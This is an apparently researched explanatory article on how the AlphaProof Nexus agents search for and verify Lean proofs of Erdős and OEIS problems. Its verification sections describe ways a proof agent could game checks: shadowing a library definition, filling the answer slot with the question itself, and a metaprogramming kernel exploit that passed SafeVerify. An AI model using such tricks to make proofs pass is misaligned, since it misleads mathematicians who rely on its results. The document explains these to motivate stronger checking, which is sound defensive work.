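Because the program is very simple, it keeps nothing from a failed episode. The agent discards Gemini's notes together with the faulty code, so the next episode starts from the same file as the last one and may repeat the same mistake. In Moalla and colleagues' h1, by contrast, when the final check rejects a file, a model summarises the conversation and the reasons for the rejection, and the next round continues from the current file with that summary.

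Agent A also has no way to measure whether a new sketch is better than the previous one, so any draft that passes the check replaces the old sketch. If Gemini replaces a good plan with a bad one and the result compiles, the good plan is lost unless a comment describes it.

### Notes instead of a transcript

Each episode begins a new conversation, and Gemini receives nothing from earlier ones except the file. The file therefore has to serve as the agent's memory. Proved lemmas stay in it as code, and everything else has to go into comments. If the episode on `sum_odd` had ended after the first error, the lower block might have looked like this:

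```lean
  -- Plan: induction on n. The base case is done.
  -- Finset.sum_range_next does not exist.
  -- Next: find the theorem that splits off the last term.
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => sorry
```

The next episode can begin with the missing theorem, without reading through the failed attempt. This matters on hard problems, where the record of a long search could run to hundreds of edits and error messages. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called its context window, and its work often gets worse well before the window is full. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report this in *Numina-Lean-Agent* for the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. With a very long context, their model followed instructions much less reliably and kept getting stuck on one key lemma. They gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context.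 That agent used a hint from another model, and the system went on to solve the problem.

Notes can also work better than a record of recent attempts. Requena and colleagues compared an agent that saw its last five attempts in full with one that kept a short set of notes and updated it after every attempt. The agent with notes proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost, and its results varied half as much between runs. Their agent kept its notes outside the Lean file and worked on competition problems, so the figures may not carry over exactly to AlphaProof Nexus, but they suggest that an agent loses little when its transcript is discarded.

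Lean checks every line of a proof but ignores comments. If Gemini wrongly writes in a comment that an approach cannot work, the comment carries over to later episodes, and Gemini is the only part of the loop that can correct it.

### The Ralph loop

Tsoukalas and colleagues call this arrangement a Ralph loop, after a technique that the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025 and named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, quote its simplest form, which is one line for a computer's command prompt:

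```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line runs a coding agent on the same instructions in an endless loop, starting each run after the previous one finishes. Each run has a fresh context, so only the agent's changes to files carry over.

Huntley deliberately reloads everything on every run. According to LinearB, a company that makes tools for software teams, he does this to avoid compaction, in which a coding tool shortens a long conversation to make room and may lose essential instructions. Summaries aren't necessarily harmful, however. In h1, summaries normally carry information from one round to the next, and one successful attempt went through 1,123 of them.

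Companies that make coding agents have since built such loops into their products. But when Lulla and colleagues reviewed what programmers had written about these loops, they found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits. One programmer they cite warns that a loop satisfies the check its designer wrote, which may not be what the designer wanted. The method suits theorem proving better than most programming because Lean can settle whether the task is complete. The warning still applies, however, if the theorem is misformalized.

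### What the prompt asks for

The prompt for agent A fits on one page. In it, the team asks Gemini to act as an expert mathematician and Lean programmer, and to keep changing the file until no `sorry` is left. The team also tells Gemini never to finish with a file that doesn't compile, because the agent would discard the whole session, and to write its findings and plans in comments.

The team also gives Gemini some mathematical advice. If Gemini gets stuck, it should look at special cases or try to prove generalisations and variants of the problem as helper lemmas. AlphaProof trained on such variants, but here Gemini writes them into the proof file. A lemma may help with the main proof, and if not, the attempt to prove it may still show where the difficulty lies. Gemini should also prefer a clever argument to a long case analysis.

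The prompt's strongest instructions are about persistence. Gemini decides when an episode ends, so it would waste most of its chances to edit if it gave up easily. The prompt calls for maximum effort in every session, "as if there is no next session", but also asks for notes for the next session. It warns that some of the problems may be open and cites the example of George Dantzig. In 1939 Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics class, copied two famous unsolved problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking they were homework. The team suggests that Gemini might likewise solve a problem because it doesn't know that the problem is supposed to be impossible.

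It is hard to know how much the story helps, because the team's published experiments compare agents and models but don't test the same agent with and without these lines. The worry behind the lines, that the model will give up, is reasonable, since Moalla and colleagues also gave h1 instructions against giving up.

### Sketches with small gaps

The basic prompt lets Gemini decide how to divide up a proof. The full-featured agent's prompt forbids Gemini to cover several steps of reasoning with a single `sorry` and asks for simple subgoals that AlphaProof can prove. It also asks Gemini to remove irrelevant hypotheses before leaving a gap, so that AlphaProof has less to consider.

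This division of labour goes back to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), whose system used Isabelle, another proof assistant. A person or a language model first wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A language model then turned it into a formal sketch, which stated the main steps but left out their proofs. Finally, an automated prover tried to prove those steps.

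One example is the claim that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*. The draft starts from the fact that (*a* − 5/28)² is never negative. Expanding the square and multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28*a*² − 10*a* + 25/28. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the claim follows. The formal sketch states these steps in order, and each is small enough for the automated prover.

On a test set of 244 competition problems, the automated prover alone solved 20.9%. It solved 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs and 38.9% with sketches based on proofs from a language model. Without the automated prover, the rate with human proofs fell to 30.3%, so both the sketches and the prover contributed.

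That system discarded a sketch if the prover could not fill every gap. AlphaProof Nexus returns an unfilled gap to Gemini, which can try another proof, split the gap into smaller ones or change the plan. Gemini also doesn't need a finished prose proof at the start, because it can work out the argument while it edits. Agents B and D still divide the work between a model that sketches and a prover that fills gaps, while in agent A Gemini does both.

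### Many runs at once

Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same file can try very different approaches. One may find the key idea in its second episode, while another follows an unworkable plan until it reaches its limit. Agent A therefore runs several subagents in parallel from the same file. As soon as one has a valid proof, the system stops the others.

If a run succeeds with probability 0.2, it fails with probability 0.8. Ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, which is about 0.11, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. For smaller chances the same formula gives:

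| Chance per run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | almost 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

These numbers are for a single problem, and applying them to an average over many problems would be too optimistic. Suppose runs succeed with probability 0.4 on half of the problems and never on the other half. The average is again 0.2, but ten runs per problem would solve only about 50% of the problems, not 89%. All subagents use the same model and the same prompt, so if a proof needs an idea that Gemini never produces, more runs won't help.

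Each extra run also costs money that could instead pay for a longer run. Moalla and colleagues compared the two options on five open Erdős problems. One long attempt by h1 did better than three attempts by agent A, at a lower average cost per success. The comparison somewhat favors h1, which also has search tools and makes better use of cached text. But the researchers also found that extending an h1 attempt could cost less than starting a new one, which suggests that a longer run can itself be worth the money. A new attempt starts from the original `sorry`, without the lemmas that the earlier attempt had proved.

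Agent A's parallel runs have the same drawback because they share nothing while they work. If one subagent proves a difficult lemma, the other nine cannot use it, and several of them may be using their budgets to try to prove the same lemma.

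## How the full-featured agent coordinates many provers

In the team's experiments, the full-featured agent (agent D) ran ten prover subagents on each problem, and unlike agent A's subagents, they shared their work. Each subagent takes a proof sketch from a shared population database, edits it for one episode and adds the new version without deleting the old one. A good plan therefore stays available even if an episode replaces it with a bad one, and when one subagent proves a difficult lemma, another can start from the sketch that contains it.

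The full-featured agent uses an evolutionary search, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps many candidates, makes variations of the better ones and repeats. Judging which proofs are better is hard because Lean only accepts or rejects them, and on an open problem it rejects every candidate until one succeeds.

### Programs that come with a score

Agent D reuses several components of AlphaEvolve, an earlier Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that gives any program one or more numerical scores. A language model receives one program to improve, along with others as inspiration, and proposes edits. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, scores the new program and stores it with its scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*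 (2025), which describes the system's use in mathematics, calls the scoring function the "fitness function", a term from evolutionary computing.

Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible graph, a network of points and lines, with a certain property. The scoring function runs each program to build a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. A program that builds a graph with 15 points scores higher than one that builds a graph with 14, even if the best possible graph has 40, so the search can improve in small steps.

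AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from this kind of gradual improvement. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues scored each program by the fewest multiplications it achieved and by how often it reached that number from different random starting points. A program could therefore improve its score by reaching that number more often, even before it broke a record.

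Tsoukalas and colleagues had no such number to work with. Lean can only tell them whether a sketch compiles and whether it is complete.

### Three unfinished proofs

An obvious substitute for a score would be to count the gaps, but a small example shows why this doesn't work. The theorem is that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every integer *n*. In Lean, the sign ∣ means "divides". One sketch, which will be called Split here, proves divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately:

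```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Another sketch, Restate, has this proof under the same first line:

```lean
  have key : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
  exact key
```

A third, Factor, writes *n*³ − *n* as *n* times *n*² − 1 and claims that 6 divides the second factor:

```lean
  have key : 6 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry
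  have factor : n ^ 3 - n = n * (n ^ 2 - 1) := by ring
  rw [factor]
  exact dvd_mul_of_dvd_right key n
```

All three compile, but only Split reduces the problem to easier ones. Counting gaps would rank it last, since it has two and the others have one each. Restate makes no progress because its gap is the original theorem. Factor is worse because its gap is impossible to fill. When *n* is 0, the missing proof would have to show that 6 divides −1.

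A mathematician sees this at a glance, and a language model can often detect it too. Agent D therefore uses a group of rater subagents to compare and rank sketches. The raters run on Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is faster than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that writes the proofs. A statistical model then turns the rankings into scores.

AlphaEvolve already let users ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as a program's simplicity, and add the grade to the other scores. In agent D, a sketch's score depends only on the raters' judgement.

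### One cycle of the search

In plain words, agent D's program is:

```
put the input file in the population database
start the prover subagents and the raters
stop when the database contains a complete proof

each prover subagent, again and again:
    choose a parent sketch and two others
    build a prompt and run an episode on the parent
    if the new sketch compiles and the theorem is unchanged:
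        try to close its remaining gaps with the cache
            and with AlphaProof
        add the sketch to the database

each rater, again and again:
    choose up to seven sketches
    rank them
    update the ratings
```

The subagents and raters run asynchronously. One prover may start a new episode while another is halfway through a long one, and the raters keep ranking whatever the database contains.

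The controller, the program that runs the search, begins each cycle by picking a parent sketch for a prover to revise and two other sketches as inspiration. The prompt contains the theorem, the parent's Lean code and a description of its plan in ordinary language. It also includes AlphaProof's results on the gaps in the two other sketches, so Gemini can see where those approaches got stuck. At the end of an episode, Gemini writes a paragraph summarising the attempt.

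The controller also gives Gemini a randomly chosen instruction, such as to break up the unsolved goals, combine ideas from earlier attempts, or try a completely new approach. Otherwise, provers that received the same parent might all continue it in the most obvious way. With different instructions, one might break Split's remaining goals into smaller ones while another drops the plan and tries induction. The technique comes from AlphaEvolve, which could fill parts of a prompt with randomly chosen alternatives.

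Gemini then edits the file and reads Lean's output, much as in agent A. The episode is limited to 90 edits and five AlphaProof queries. The prompt includes instructions to use both tools exhaustively and to aim for 8 to 10 small changes, along with examples of bad sketches and of good and bad definitions.

When the episode ends, the software checks that the target theorem has not changed. It then lists the remaining gaps and tries to close them with AlphaProof, which can finish a proof after Gemini has stopped working on it. If all the gaps are closed, the assembled proof goes to SafeVerify for the final check. If any remain, the sketch enters the database with those gaps marked `sorry` and AlphaProof's results on each one.

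### What AlphaProof returns

AlphaProof, the prover trained by reinforcement learning, tries to fill the gaps in Gemini's plan. In the published pseudocode, it receives every open goal in the current sketch in a single query. For each goal, it can return a proof, a disproof or neither.

If AlphaProof finds a proof, the software inserts it in place of the `sorry`. For Split, AlphaProof would probably prove both goals at once, and the theorem would be finished.

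A disproof can be just as useful. Lean accepted Factor because `sorry` closes any goal, whether it is true or false. Without a disproof, Gemini might spend several episodes trying to prove that 6 divides *n*² − 1. AlphaProof could find the counterexample *n* = 0, which would show that the plan needs to change.

However, a disproof applies only to the exact goal Gemini wrote. If *n* shares no factor with 6 other than 1, then 6 does divide *n*² − 1, as with 5² − 1 = 24 and 7² − 1 = 48. Gemini is instructed to remove irrelevant hypotheses. If it removed the hypothesis about common factors by mistake, AlphaProof could correctly disprove the remaining goal even though the plan was sound. Gemini would then have to identify the missing hypothesis as the problem.

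When AlphaProof finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the software turns its response into written feedback for later prompts. This outcome is the hardest to interpret because the goal may be false, true but very difficult, or slightly too hard for the budget.

That budget is typically 400 simulations per goal, each a pass down AlphaProof's search tree, with a strict time limit as well. These limits keep the system from stalling on hopeless goals, but a true step that needs a long search will probably remain unproved.

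The team chose to use the computing power for Gemini rather than for AlphaProof's stronger mode, which trains on variants of a single problem. That mode had taken days per problem at the Olympiad, and a single sketch may contain many gaps.

### The goal cache

Ten provers working on the same theorem often need the same lemma, so Agent D keeps a shared cache of goals that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved. Before sending a gap to AlphaProof, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the goal and all its hypotheses. If the hash matches an entry in the cache, the software reuses the stored result. A proof found for one sketch can fill a gap in another within moments.

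The match has to be exact. In Split, the gap for `h3` comes after `h2`, so Lean lists `h2` among the facts available:

```
n : ℤ
h2 : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
⊢ 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

Another prover might write the same plan in the opposite order. Its goal about divisibility by 3 would then come first, without `h2`:

```
n : ℤ
⊢ 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

The task is mathematically the same, since `h2` doesn't help. But the different hypotheses produce different codes, so AlphaProof would have to solve the goal twice. If Gemini removes `h2` before leaving the gap, the two goals match. The instruction to remove irrelevant hypotheses therefore makes cache matches more likely, as well as helping AlphaProof.

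The cache saves work only on settled goals. If AlphaProof fails to settle a goal, the software appears to send it again when a later sketch contains it. Retrying can help because AlphaProof's search is partly random.

### What the raters reward

The team prompts the raters to act as tournament judges. A rater summarises the strategy of each sketch, compares the sketches and gives a ranking such as 2 > 1 = 3, where the equals sign marks a tie.

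The most important criterion is whether the strategy could work for the whole theorem. The raters should penalise sketches that depend on brute-force computation. For example, a sketch that checks that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every *n* up to 1,000 would prove a thousand cases without bringing a general proof any closer. The team also mentions diversity in the prompt because it wants the search to explore several promising lines of reasoning.

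The quality of the gaps comes next. A good gap is a routine or technical step, like the two in Split. A bad gap, which the prompt calls a "miracle", hides the central idea of the proof. The raters should prefer a sketch with good gaps to one with a dead-end strategy, even if AlphaProof has failed to close the good gaps. Without this rule, the raters could easily give too much weight to AlphaProof's results, which are the only hard evidence they have. Rewarding sketches for the number of goals AlphaProof closed would encourage Gemini to state many easy lemmas that don't advance the proof.

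Logical correctness is third on the list, but the prompt also treats false claims and circular reasoning as critical flaws, so Factor and Restate should both do badly. The raters should ignore technical failures such as timeouts.

The raters can be wrong. They may favor a clearly written but hopeless plan, and because the raters and provers are all Gemini models, they may tend to miss the same ideas. A mistaken ranking can waste money or push a good sketch out of consideration, but it cannot make the system accept a false proof, because SafeVerify does not use the ratings.

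### From rankings to strengths

The team uses the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, because it accounts for the strength of the sketches each one is ranked against. A sketch's average position would be misleading, since third place among seven excellent sketches may be better than first place among seven poor ones. A single ranking gives little information, because another rater might order the same sketches differently.

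The model gives each sketch a strength, written λ, which is a positive number. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The chance that a sketch comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of all the sketches being compared. The model then removes the winner and chooses second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. For three sketches A, B and C, this gives:

```
P(A, then B, then C) = λA / (λA + λB + λC)  ×  λB / (λB + λC)
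```

Suppose Split has strength 2, and Restate and Factor each have strength 1. The total is 4, so Split has a 2/4 or one-half chance of ranking first, and the other two have a one-quarter chance each. All six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Split, Restate, Factor | 2/4 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Split, Factor, Restate | 2/4 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Restate, Split, Factor | 1/4 × 2/3 | 1/6 |
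| Factor, Split, Restate | 1/4 × 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Restate, Factor, Split | 1/4 × 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Factor, Restate, Split | 1/4 × 1/3 | 1/12 |

So Split would come last in one ranking out of six, even though it is twice as strong as either rival. The model allows for inconsistent raters, so one bad result isn't decisive.

Agent D has to work backward from the rankings to the strengths. If raters put Split above Restate in about two-thirds of many rankings, Split is probably about twice as strong. A ranking of seven sketches contains 21 such pairs, so each call to a rater provides a good deal of information. Longer lists would provide more, but the rater would have to read more Lean code at once. The team found seven to be a good compromise.

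Before seeing any rankings, the software needs a starting assumption about how strengths vary, which statisticians call a prior. The team builds it in two layers. Each sketch has a rate *r*, drawn at random from an exponential distribution, and *r* in turn determines the distribution of λ. Averaging over all values of *r* gives a simple formula:

```
density of r            e^(−r)
density of λ, given r   r · e^(−rλ)
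density of λ overall    1 / (1 + λ)²

chance that λ exceeds x:   1 / (1 + x)
```

A sketch that no rater has seen therefore has an even chance of a strength above 1 and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of a strength above 10. If *r* were always 1, the chance of exceeding 10 would be about 1 in 22,000. Because the two-layer prior makes very high strengths more probable, a few good rankings can raise a sketch's estimated strength substantially. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the exact settings to make relatively little difference, though.

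No simple formula gives the sketches' strengths from the rankings, so the software estimates them with Gibbs sampling. This method repeatedly redraws each unknown quantity at random from a distribution that depends on the rankings and the current values of the other unknowns. The software discards the first 200 rounds, which still depend on the starting values, and averages each sketch's strength over the next 1,000.

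It then converts the average to an Elo rating, on a scale like the one that chess players use:

```
Elo = 1200 + 400 · log10(λ)
```

| Strength λ | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 |
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | about 1320 |
| 10 | 1600 |
| 100 | 2000 |

Every tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points to a sketch's rating. A sketch rated 1600 is therefore ten times as strong as one rated 1200 and should rank above it in 10 out of 11 comparisons, or about 91% of the time. Because the scale is logarithmic, strengths of 1, 10 and 100 become evenly spaced ratings, so a few very strong sketches don't make all the others look equally weak.

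### Which sketches the raters compare

The database may come to hold many sketches, and raters would waste effort comparing the obviously bad ones repeatedly. The software therefore chooses sketches for each comparison by Thompson sampling, which divides effort between options that look good and options that are still uncertain. For every sketch, it draws a strength at random from the values that fit the rankings so far, then selects the sketch with the highest draw. It does this seven times.

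Suppose raters have compared one sketch so often that its strength is almost certainly close to 3, and another sketch has just arrived. By the formula above, the new sketch's draw exceeds 3 with probability 1/4, so the software will often choose it for a comparison ahead of the first, although its typical strength is much lower. If the raters then rank it last, its plausible strengths fall and the software selects it less often.

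The same sketch can win several of the seven draws. The software removes the duplicates and fills their places with the sketches whose strengths are most uncertain. When a rater declares a tie, the software breaks it at random, with probabilities based on the estimated strengths, because the Plackett–Luce model does not allow ties.

### Choosing the next parent

The ratings would be of little use if every prover simply took the top-rated sketch. All ten would then work on the same plan, and if it was a dead end the whole search would be stuck. Agent D limits the choice of parents to the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and picks among them with a rule called P-UCB:

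```
score = q + c · √(total visits) / (v + 1)
```

Here *q* is the sketch's Elo rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *v* is the number of times the sketch has served as a parent. "Total visits" is the sum of *v* over all 64 sketches. The team chose both the limit of 64 and the value of the constant *c*, 0.2, by trial. AlphaProof's tree search uses a very similar formula to balance promising and neglected tactics, but agent D's version has no term for a network's predictions.

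In the following example, the 64 sketches have ratings between 1200 and 1600 and have had 400 visits in total. The square root of 400 is 20, so the second part of the score is 4/(*v* + 1).

| Sketch | Elo | *q* | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated | 1600 | 1.0 | 39 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Rarely visited | 1360 | 0.4 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.20 |

The rarely visited sketch wins despite a rating 240 points lower. Its visit count then rises to 5, which cuts its bonus to about 0.67 and its score to about 1.07. If these two are the leading candidates, the next prover that needs a parent will get the top-rated sketch. Because each choice changes the scores for the next one, the provers spread out over different plans without exchanging messages.

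With these settings, the rule strongly favours sketches that no prover has tried. An unvisited sketch has a bonus of 0.2 times the square root of the total, and a sketch with one visit has half that. Once the total passes 100, the bonus for an unvisited sketch is more than 2, so even the lowest-rated of the 64 sketches, if unvisited, outscores a top-rated sketch that has had one visit. From then on, every new sketch that enters the top 64 gets a turn before any prover returns to an old one. The ratings then matter most for deciding which sketches enter the top 64.

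AlphaEvolve kept its programs varied in a different way, using a database that drew on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each of many types. The database also drew on island models, in which separate populations develop side by side. Both methods help when selecting programs by numerical score would otherwise let one successful family take over.

### Agents B and C

Agents B and C each have only one of agent D's two additions.

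| Agent | AlphaProof | Shared database and raters | Subagents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 1 |
| B | Yes | No | 1 |
| C | No | Yes | 10 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 10 |

The last column gives the set-up in the team's comparison, where each attempt by agent A or B used one subagent. The researchers later grouped these attempts to represent parallel runs.

In agent B, each subagent works alone on its own sketch, so if Gemini abandons a good plan, there is no database to recover that plan from. In agent C, Gemini has to prove every gap itself. A false lemma like the one in Factor can last longer in agent C because only Gemini's reasoning, or a rater's, can expose it.

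## How proofs and problem statements are checked

When AlphaProof Nexus returns a finished proof, software can check very thoroughly whether the code proves the Lean statement at the top of the file. A person who knows the mathematics must still check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Lean's manual tells readers to treat these as separate questions.

### From the first edit to SafeVerify

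The first two checks happen during the search. The software compiles the file after every edit, and at the end of each episode it checks that the target theorem has not changed.

Once no gaps remain, the proof goes to SafeVerify, a program by a developer known as GasStationManager. SafeVerify takes two compiled files, one containing the original theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other containing the submitted proof. It runs the submitted proof through Lean's kernel again, checks that the theorem matches the original, and rejects proofs that use forbidden axioms. These include `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, so a proof that depends on a `sorry` hidden in a distant lemma also fails.

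SafeVerify compares compiled files, which matters because the same text can have different meanings in Lean. For example, Erdős problem 125 is whether a positive share of all numbers can be written as the sum of a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The Lean statement finds the digits with a library function called `digits`. Gemini may write its own definitions in the block above the theorem, and if it defined a new function called `digits` there, Lean would use that one instead.

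If the new function always returned an empty list, no number would have a forbidden digit, so every number would count as a sum and it would be easy to prove that the share is positive. The theorem would look the same on the page, but the compiled statement would refer to the new function by its full name, which differs from the library function's, so the comparison would fail.

All of this happens in isolated containers that run Lean 4.27. Lean's tactics are programs, so they can do anything a program can, including altering files. According to Lean's manual, if malicious code compromises the computer, no later check on that computer can be trusted. The containers are meant to keep the code Gemini writes away from the rest of the system.

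### A false proof that passed

SafeVerify has accepted a false proof at least once. In a January thread on the Lean forum, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) posted a short file that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The file contained no `sorry`, and the only axiom Lean listed was the harmless `propext`.

The file used metaprogramming, code that works on Lean itself, to give the kernel a corrupted number that ordinary Lean code cannot produce. The kernel's fast arithmetic then produced a contradiction, because one calculation found that the number was not above a certain bound and another found that it was not at or below that bound. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

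GasStationManager released a fix within six hours. SafeVerify was supposed to reject definitions marked as unsafe, but it looked for them only after a step that had already left them out. The fix made it look before that step.

Comparator, a checker from Lean's developers, had rejected the file all along. It writes a proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the corrupted number into an ordinary one, for which the argument fails. Henrik Böving, who worked on comparator, explained in the thread that everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts to run fast. He thinks a separate checker should handle hostile files.

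This flaw is unlikely to have affected AlphaProof Nexus. The team took its Erdős statements from a public collection in early February, a month after the fix. Exploiting the flaw also requires commands that ordinary proofs don't need, and anyone can search the published files for them.

### What one still has to trust

Lean's manual sets out a series of increasingly strict checks, and a later version, in The Lean Language Reference, adds external checkers to the strictest one:

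| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals gaps and extra axioms in everything the proof cites |
| `lean4checker` | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, to catch theorems that bypassed it |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted copy |
| Comparator with external checkers | Guards against bugs in Lean's own kernel |

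SafeVerify compares the theorem with a trusted original, as comparator does, but it loads Lean's compiled files directly, as `lean4checker` does. That is why both SafeVerify and `lean4checker` wrongly accepted Hanson's file. The manual recommends comparator for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. A claim to have solved a famous open problem is arguably high-risk too.

Several bugs found in 2026 show why the last row is there. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) says that the kernel bug behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could also get past comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that another July bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, could not get past comparator.

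Checking a proof with a second kernel helps only if that kernel doesn't have the same bug as the first. The Lean Language Reference also describes a bug that led both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel, to accept the same invalid proof. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have this bug. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs checkers on invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how few they accept.

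Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof that earned the blue ticks, this time because of a fault outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text. The security company's researchers found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

The team's containers use Lean 4.27, which is older than all these fixes. Openwall (2026), which publishes security notices, lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable to the Collatz bug, and the string fault affects every stable version up to 4.33.1. Rechecking the proofs with a version that has the fixes would avoid these faults, though updating old files can take some work. Tsoukalas and colleagues selected 500 integer-sequence problems but had to drop 8 that a Lean upgrade made incompatible.

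Even if none of this software had bugs, a reader would still have to trust the library's definitions. If Mathlib defined `digits` wrongly, a valid proof about `digits` would not prove the intended claim about a number's actual digits.

### How much of a file a person has to read

Small details can change what a Lean statement means. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to state that 3/2 = 1.5 but doesn't specify the type of number. Lean takes 3 and 2 to be natural numbers, for which division drops the remainder, so it accepts a proof that 3/2 = 1.

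Other common errors are missing assumptions, conditions that apply to the wrong part of a statement, and definitions that differ from the usual ones. Yanahama and Sannai cite Boris Alexeev, who found many such errors while translating Erdős problems into Lean. Some statements mixed up variables or boundaries, and others described an entirely different problem.

A reviewer needs to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, and the definitions that those use in turn. The kernel has already checked the proof, so a badly chosen helper lemma cannot make it invalid. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program that finds the parts to read automatically, leaving out Lean's standard library and Mathlib, which they assume to be correct. For a Lean proof of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, the program cut the items to review from 1,963 to 5. In a cryptography project that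 consists largely of definitions, it removed only about 27% of the items on average.

The Erdős proofs are closer to the first case. A person wrote each statement, and the reviewer can concentrate on those few lines however long the proof is.

### Review after each solution

The Erdős statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of unsolved problems in Lean. After the agent solved one, experts on the team compared the Lean statement with the original problem, so they had to check only nine of the 353 statements.

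The drawback is that a mistake in the formal statement of an unsolved problem can easily go unnoticed. The agent may have used its whole budget on a statement that was harder than the real question, or on one that nobody had asked. The reviewers were also part of the team that wanted the results, although the team posted several results on the Erdős Problems website, where other mathematicians could object. An outsider supplied the correction in at least one case.

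### Questions with a slot for the answer

Many Erdős problems are yes-or-no questions, but a Lean theorem has to make a claim. Formal Conjectures handles this with a slot called `answer( )`. Take the question of whether *n* must be even whenever *n*² is even. In Lean it might look like this:

```lean
theorem even_root :
    answer(True) ↔ ∀ n : ℕ, Even (n ^ 2) → Even n := by
  sorry
```

The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and ∀ means "for every". The theorem means that the answer is yes if the slot contains `True`, and no if it contains `False`. In AlphaProof Nexus, the slot is one of the values that Gemini may change, so Gemini can switch between the two answers. The check that the theorem hasn't changed has to make an exception for this slot.

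This freedom creates a loophole, because Lean accepts any statement in the slot, including the question itself:

```lean
theorem even_root :
    answer(∀ n : ℕ, Even (n ^ 2) → Even n) ↔
      ∀ n : ℕ, Even (n ^ 2) → Even n := by
  exact Iff.rfl
```

`Iff.rfl` proves that any statement is equivalent to itself. The file compiles with no `sorry` or forbidden axiom, but it doesn't answer the question.

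For yes-or-no questions, a reviewer only has to check that the slot contains `True` or `False`. Answers to questions that ask for a number or a formula are harder to check. If a problem asks for the largest number that divides *n*³ − *n* for every *n*, the useful answer is 6, but Lean would also accept an expression that just restates the question, because it is correct. Other formulas simplify the problem a little, and a compiler cannot decide whether one of them counts as a solution, a question on which mathematicians may disagree.

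### Test lemmas for integer sequences

The team also ran the agent on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a large public catalogue. Gemini translated these problems into Lean, so the risk of misformalization was greater. As a check, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" before attempting a conjecture. These lemmas state that the Lean definition produces the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia.

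One of the sequences counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, *n*} whose average is a whole number. For *n* = 3, the subsets {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} qualify, so the third term is 5. A definition with three test lemmas could look like this:

```lean
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
    (fun s => s.Nonempty ∧ s.card ∣ ∑ i ∈ s, i)).card

lemma a_one : a 1 = 1 := by sorry
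lemma a_two : a 2 = 2 := by sorry
lemma a_three : a 3 = 5 := by sorry
```

The definition goes through all the subsets and counts those that are nonempty and whose size divides their sum. Two plausible mistakes would change the terms:

| Definition | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Without "nonempty" | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average computed by natural-number division | 1 | 3 | 7 |

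If the translator leaves out "nonempty", the empty set also counts, because 0 divides 0 in Lean. The first test lemma is then false, so the agent cannot prove it. The last row shows the mistake from the 3/2 example. Natural-number division always gives a whole number, so every nonempty subset qualifies. This version passes the first test but fails the second, so it helps to test several terms.

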